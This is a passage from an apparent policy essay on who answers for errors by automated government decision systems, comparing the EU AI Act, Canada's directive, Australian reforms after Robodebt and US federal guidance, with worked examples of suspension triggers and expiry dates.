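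HelloCare (2026), an Australian news site on aged care, reported in June that people had made 989 requests for a review since the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous financial year. According to Aged Care Guide, reviewers had upheld 92 results and changed or cancelled 132, while 215 requests were withdrawn and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed or cancelled 59 per cent of the results they ruled on, which shows that the reviews were worth having. This figure can't be taken as the algorithm's overall error rate, because people mostly ask for a review when something looks wrong.

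The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, reported on the home care algorithm on 26 October 2026 and called the department's handling of it unreasonable. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as saying that the department "may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created. He did not measure whether the algorithm's results were clinically right, and recommended that independent experts do so. He also wanted parliament to let assessors override the algorithm. In July, Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026) had reported that the Senate passed a bill to allow this, against the government's votes. The government prefers a review in exceptional circumstances, which is expected to begin in January 2027, according to EconoTimes'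 *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

An expiry date puts the burden of acting on the people who want to keep the system. If the system's authority to decide claims lapses every twelve months, the director has to produce new test results to renew it. Without an expiry date, somebody has to build a case for stopping the system, and the people with the relevant evidence may work for the office or the contractor. Renewal will be a formality unless the office can still decide claims after the authority lapses.

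A power to suspend the system works best when the office fixes the trigger in advance. For example, an auditor might check 250 randomly chosen claims a month and send the affected kinds of claim to caseworkers whenever she found two or more errors. If the system's true error rate were 0.1 per cent, this would happen by chance in fewer than 3 per cent of months, but if the rate rose to 1 per cent, it would happen in about 71 per cent. The auditor should be able to order the suspension herself, because the director who bought the system may be reluctant to.

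None of this helps when a mistake can't be undone. If the state deports someone to a country where he is killed, a review three weeks later is useless to him and no reserve can compensate him. There is therefore a good case for forbidding a machine to make such decisions alone. But inaction can be irreversible too. If a child-protection office leaves a child with a violent parent, it may not get another chance to intervene, and a machine might recognise the danger sooner than a person would. A legislature could meet this objection by letting the machine order an urgent visit but not the removal of the child. If machines eventually made far fewer fatal mistakes than officials, the prohibition itself would cause deaths, and the legislature would have to reconsider it. That would be hard to establish, however, because testing is worst at measuring very rare errors.

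### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if a public authority uses it to assess whether people are entitled to essential benefits. Article 14 requires the supplier to build such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the office to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend it if it seems to pose a risk. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use, and to set out what they will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain.

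None of these duties applies to a benefits system yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, the deadline is August 2028. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight, record-keeping and risk management among the requirements that the European Commission had proposed to delay.

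The Act divides responsibility between the supplier and the office, and both answer mainly to regulators. It leaves compensation to other laws. The Act makes little use of independent evaluators here, since the supplier of a benefits system may itself assess whether the system complies. Article 86 gives affected people the right to have the office explain the system's role in a decision about them. Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights organisation, has published a study of this right.

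### Canada's directive

Canada's approach is closer to the Senior Managers Regime. The version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in force in 2024 makes a particular senior civil servant, usually the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for each system. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive also covers systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision.

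The responsible official must complete and publish an impact assessment before launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways to reduce it. The answers place the system at one of four levels, based partly on whether its effects can be reversed. A machine may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at level III, where effects can be difficult to reverse, and at level IV, where they are irreversible. The department's most senior civil servant must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV system.

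Much therefore depends on the questionnaire. If the hypothetical benefits office were Canadian and its machine were rated level II, the machine could decide all 200,000 claims. At level III, the office would have to keep the twenty caseworkers it hoped to replace. The official who completes the assessment has an obvious interest in the lower rating, though outsiders can object once the assessment is published.

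The directive is stronger on suppliers. The government must keep the right to test proprietary software for an audit or a court case, and to let outside experts examine it. At the higher levels, experts must also review the system before launch, and the department must publish at least a summary of their findings. But the directive attaches no consequence to a careless review. Someone who receives a wrong decision can use any existing routes of challenge, but the directive creates no compensation fund.

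### Australia after Robodebt

In Australia, the *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts federal legislation, requires any provision that authorises automated decisions to nominate a natural person, by position or title, with ultimate responsibility. Such provisions usually do this with a deeming rule. The note allows the agency itself to be the nominee in some cases, although an agency is not a natural person. It warns drafters that Senate committees will look closely at any provision that automates discretion.

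The Robodebt commission made two main recommendations on automation, a legal framework for automated government services and a body to monitor and audit them. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* reports that the government accepted both. The rules were scattered at the time, and the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of legislation that authorised automated decisions, some without any safeguards. BTW Media reports that the government's March 2026 update still listed the framework and the audit work as ongoing. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* later reported that the government had asked the attorney-general to lead work on the framework.

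In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), which promises human oversight, power to override high-risk decisions, and a right to a fast review. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own plan. Barlow's *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns* reports that another bill would allow automated discretionary decisions in the national disability scheme.

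The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms* says that parliament amended the Public Service Act so that former agency heads can be held to account for breaches of the code of conduct, which makes it harder for the most senior officials to avoid responsibility by leaving. But the aged care algorithm appeared two years after the Royal Commission reported, and UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the Ombudsman found the department had not followed the commission's recommendations on transparency. Naming a responsible person evidently did not ensure that anybody who met the older person could correct a mistake.

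### American federal guidance

The American rules for federal agencies, set out in the Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025), come closest to assigning responsibility to whoever approved the system. The memo calls a use of AI "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. The agency must test such a system before launch and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official then signs to accept the risk.

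The signature is a simple device, and it would have helped in all four scandals in the previous section, where investigators spent years finding out who had approved what. But the memo tells agencies to let accountable officials accept risk "at the lowest appropriate level". A junior official could end up signing for a system that her superiors had already decided to buy, and she would then take the blame for their decision if the system failed.

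The memo also includes several of the limits described above. People must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, though only "when appropriate". Agencies must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement but has to certify every year that the waiver is still valid, report it to the White House budget office and normally publish a summary.

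Whether the safeguards apply depends on whether a use of AI counts as high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, issued guidance on this. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, AI that summarises an application is generally not high-impact if an official then reviews the underlying record independently. If the official merely approves the output, the safeguards apply. The test is sensible, but agencies apply it to themselves, and a hurried official can easily claim to have read the record.

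A separate memo covers suppliers of large language models. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) explains that agencies must require these models to be truthful and politically neutral, obtain information from the vendor, and be able to end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. Ending the contract penalizes the vendor but does not compensate a person whom the model has wronged. Compensation without fault is especially hard to obtain under American law. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), where homeowners claimed that sonic booms from military aircraft had damaged their house, the Supreme Court held that the federal statute on claims against the government does not allow strict liability.

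| | EU | Canada | Australia | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office holder | The office must oversee the system and explain its role, from December 2027 at the earliest for oversight | Senior official in charge of the programme | Named person or agency under each statute | Agency heads set up the controls |
| Approving official | No individual named | Approval by rank at levels III and IV | Former agency heads can face conduct findings | Signature that accepts the risk |
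| State pays without fault | No | No | No | No |
| Supplier | Duties of design and documentation | Must allow tests and audits | No general rule | Disclosure and loss of contract, for language models |
| Evaluator | Mostly the supplier itself | Published expert review | Monitoring body accepted but unfinished | Reviewer inside the agency |

All four rely mainly on officials, and none of these rules promises money to somebody wronged by a system that everyone had tested properly.

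### Whether responsibility deters useful systems

A director who expects to lose her post over a machine's mistake may not use the machine. Some people in the American government think this is already happening. Federal News Network's *OPM calls for wider AI adoption in federal hiring process* (2026) quotes Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, as saying agencies had been "overly cautious" about AI in hiring. Gabe Menchaca, a policy analyst who used to work at the White House budget office, told the same outlet that agencies are "super risk-averse" and wait for OPM to tell them something is allowed.

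An official who would be punished for every wrong decision by a machine has reason to reject it, even if it makes fewer errors than caseworkers. In the example of 20 wrong decisions by a system and 150 by caseworkers, rejecting the system does £650,000 of extra harm a year. Nobody will summon the official to explain the caseworkers' errors, because the office has always made them. This is a serious objection to punishing officials for every machine error.

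It is much weaker against making her answer for her choice. If the committee asks her to justify how the office decides claims, whether by machine or by hand, she would also have to defend keeping the caseworkers. She would be safe if she had compared the two honestly and taken reasonable steps, and the state could pay the 20 people without blaming her. Menchaca's remark gives this reply some support. He expects agencies to experiment more now that OPM has told them what counts as high-risk, which suggests that they held back partly because they didn't know what they would have to answer for.

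Experience in banking is mixed. Most banks told their regulator in 2020 that the Senior Managers Regime had improved behaviour, though banks have an incentive to tell their regulator this. In 2025 the British government proposed halving the regime's burden on firms because it thought the paperwork was holding them back. Neither fact shows whether the regime has stopped any bank from adopting a useful system.

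The reply also assumes that the forum won't punish a director who took reasonable steps. A statute can make reasonable steps a defence against a fine, but it can't stop a minister from moving the director to another job after a week of bad headlines. She would be in a stronger position if the office had published her tests and reasons before anything went wrong, because the minister would then have to say what the director should have done differently.
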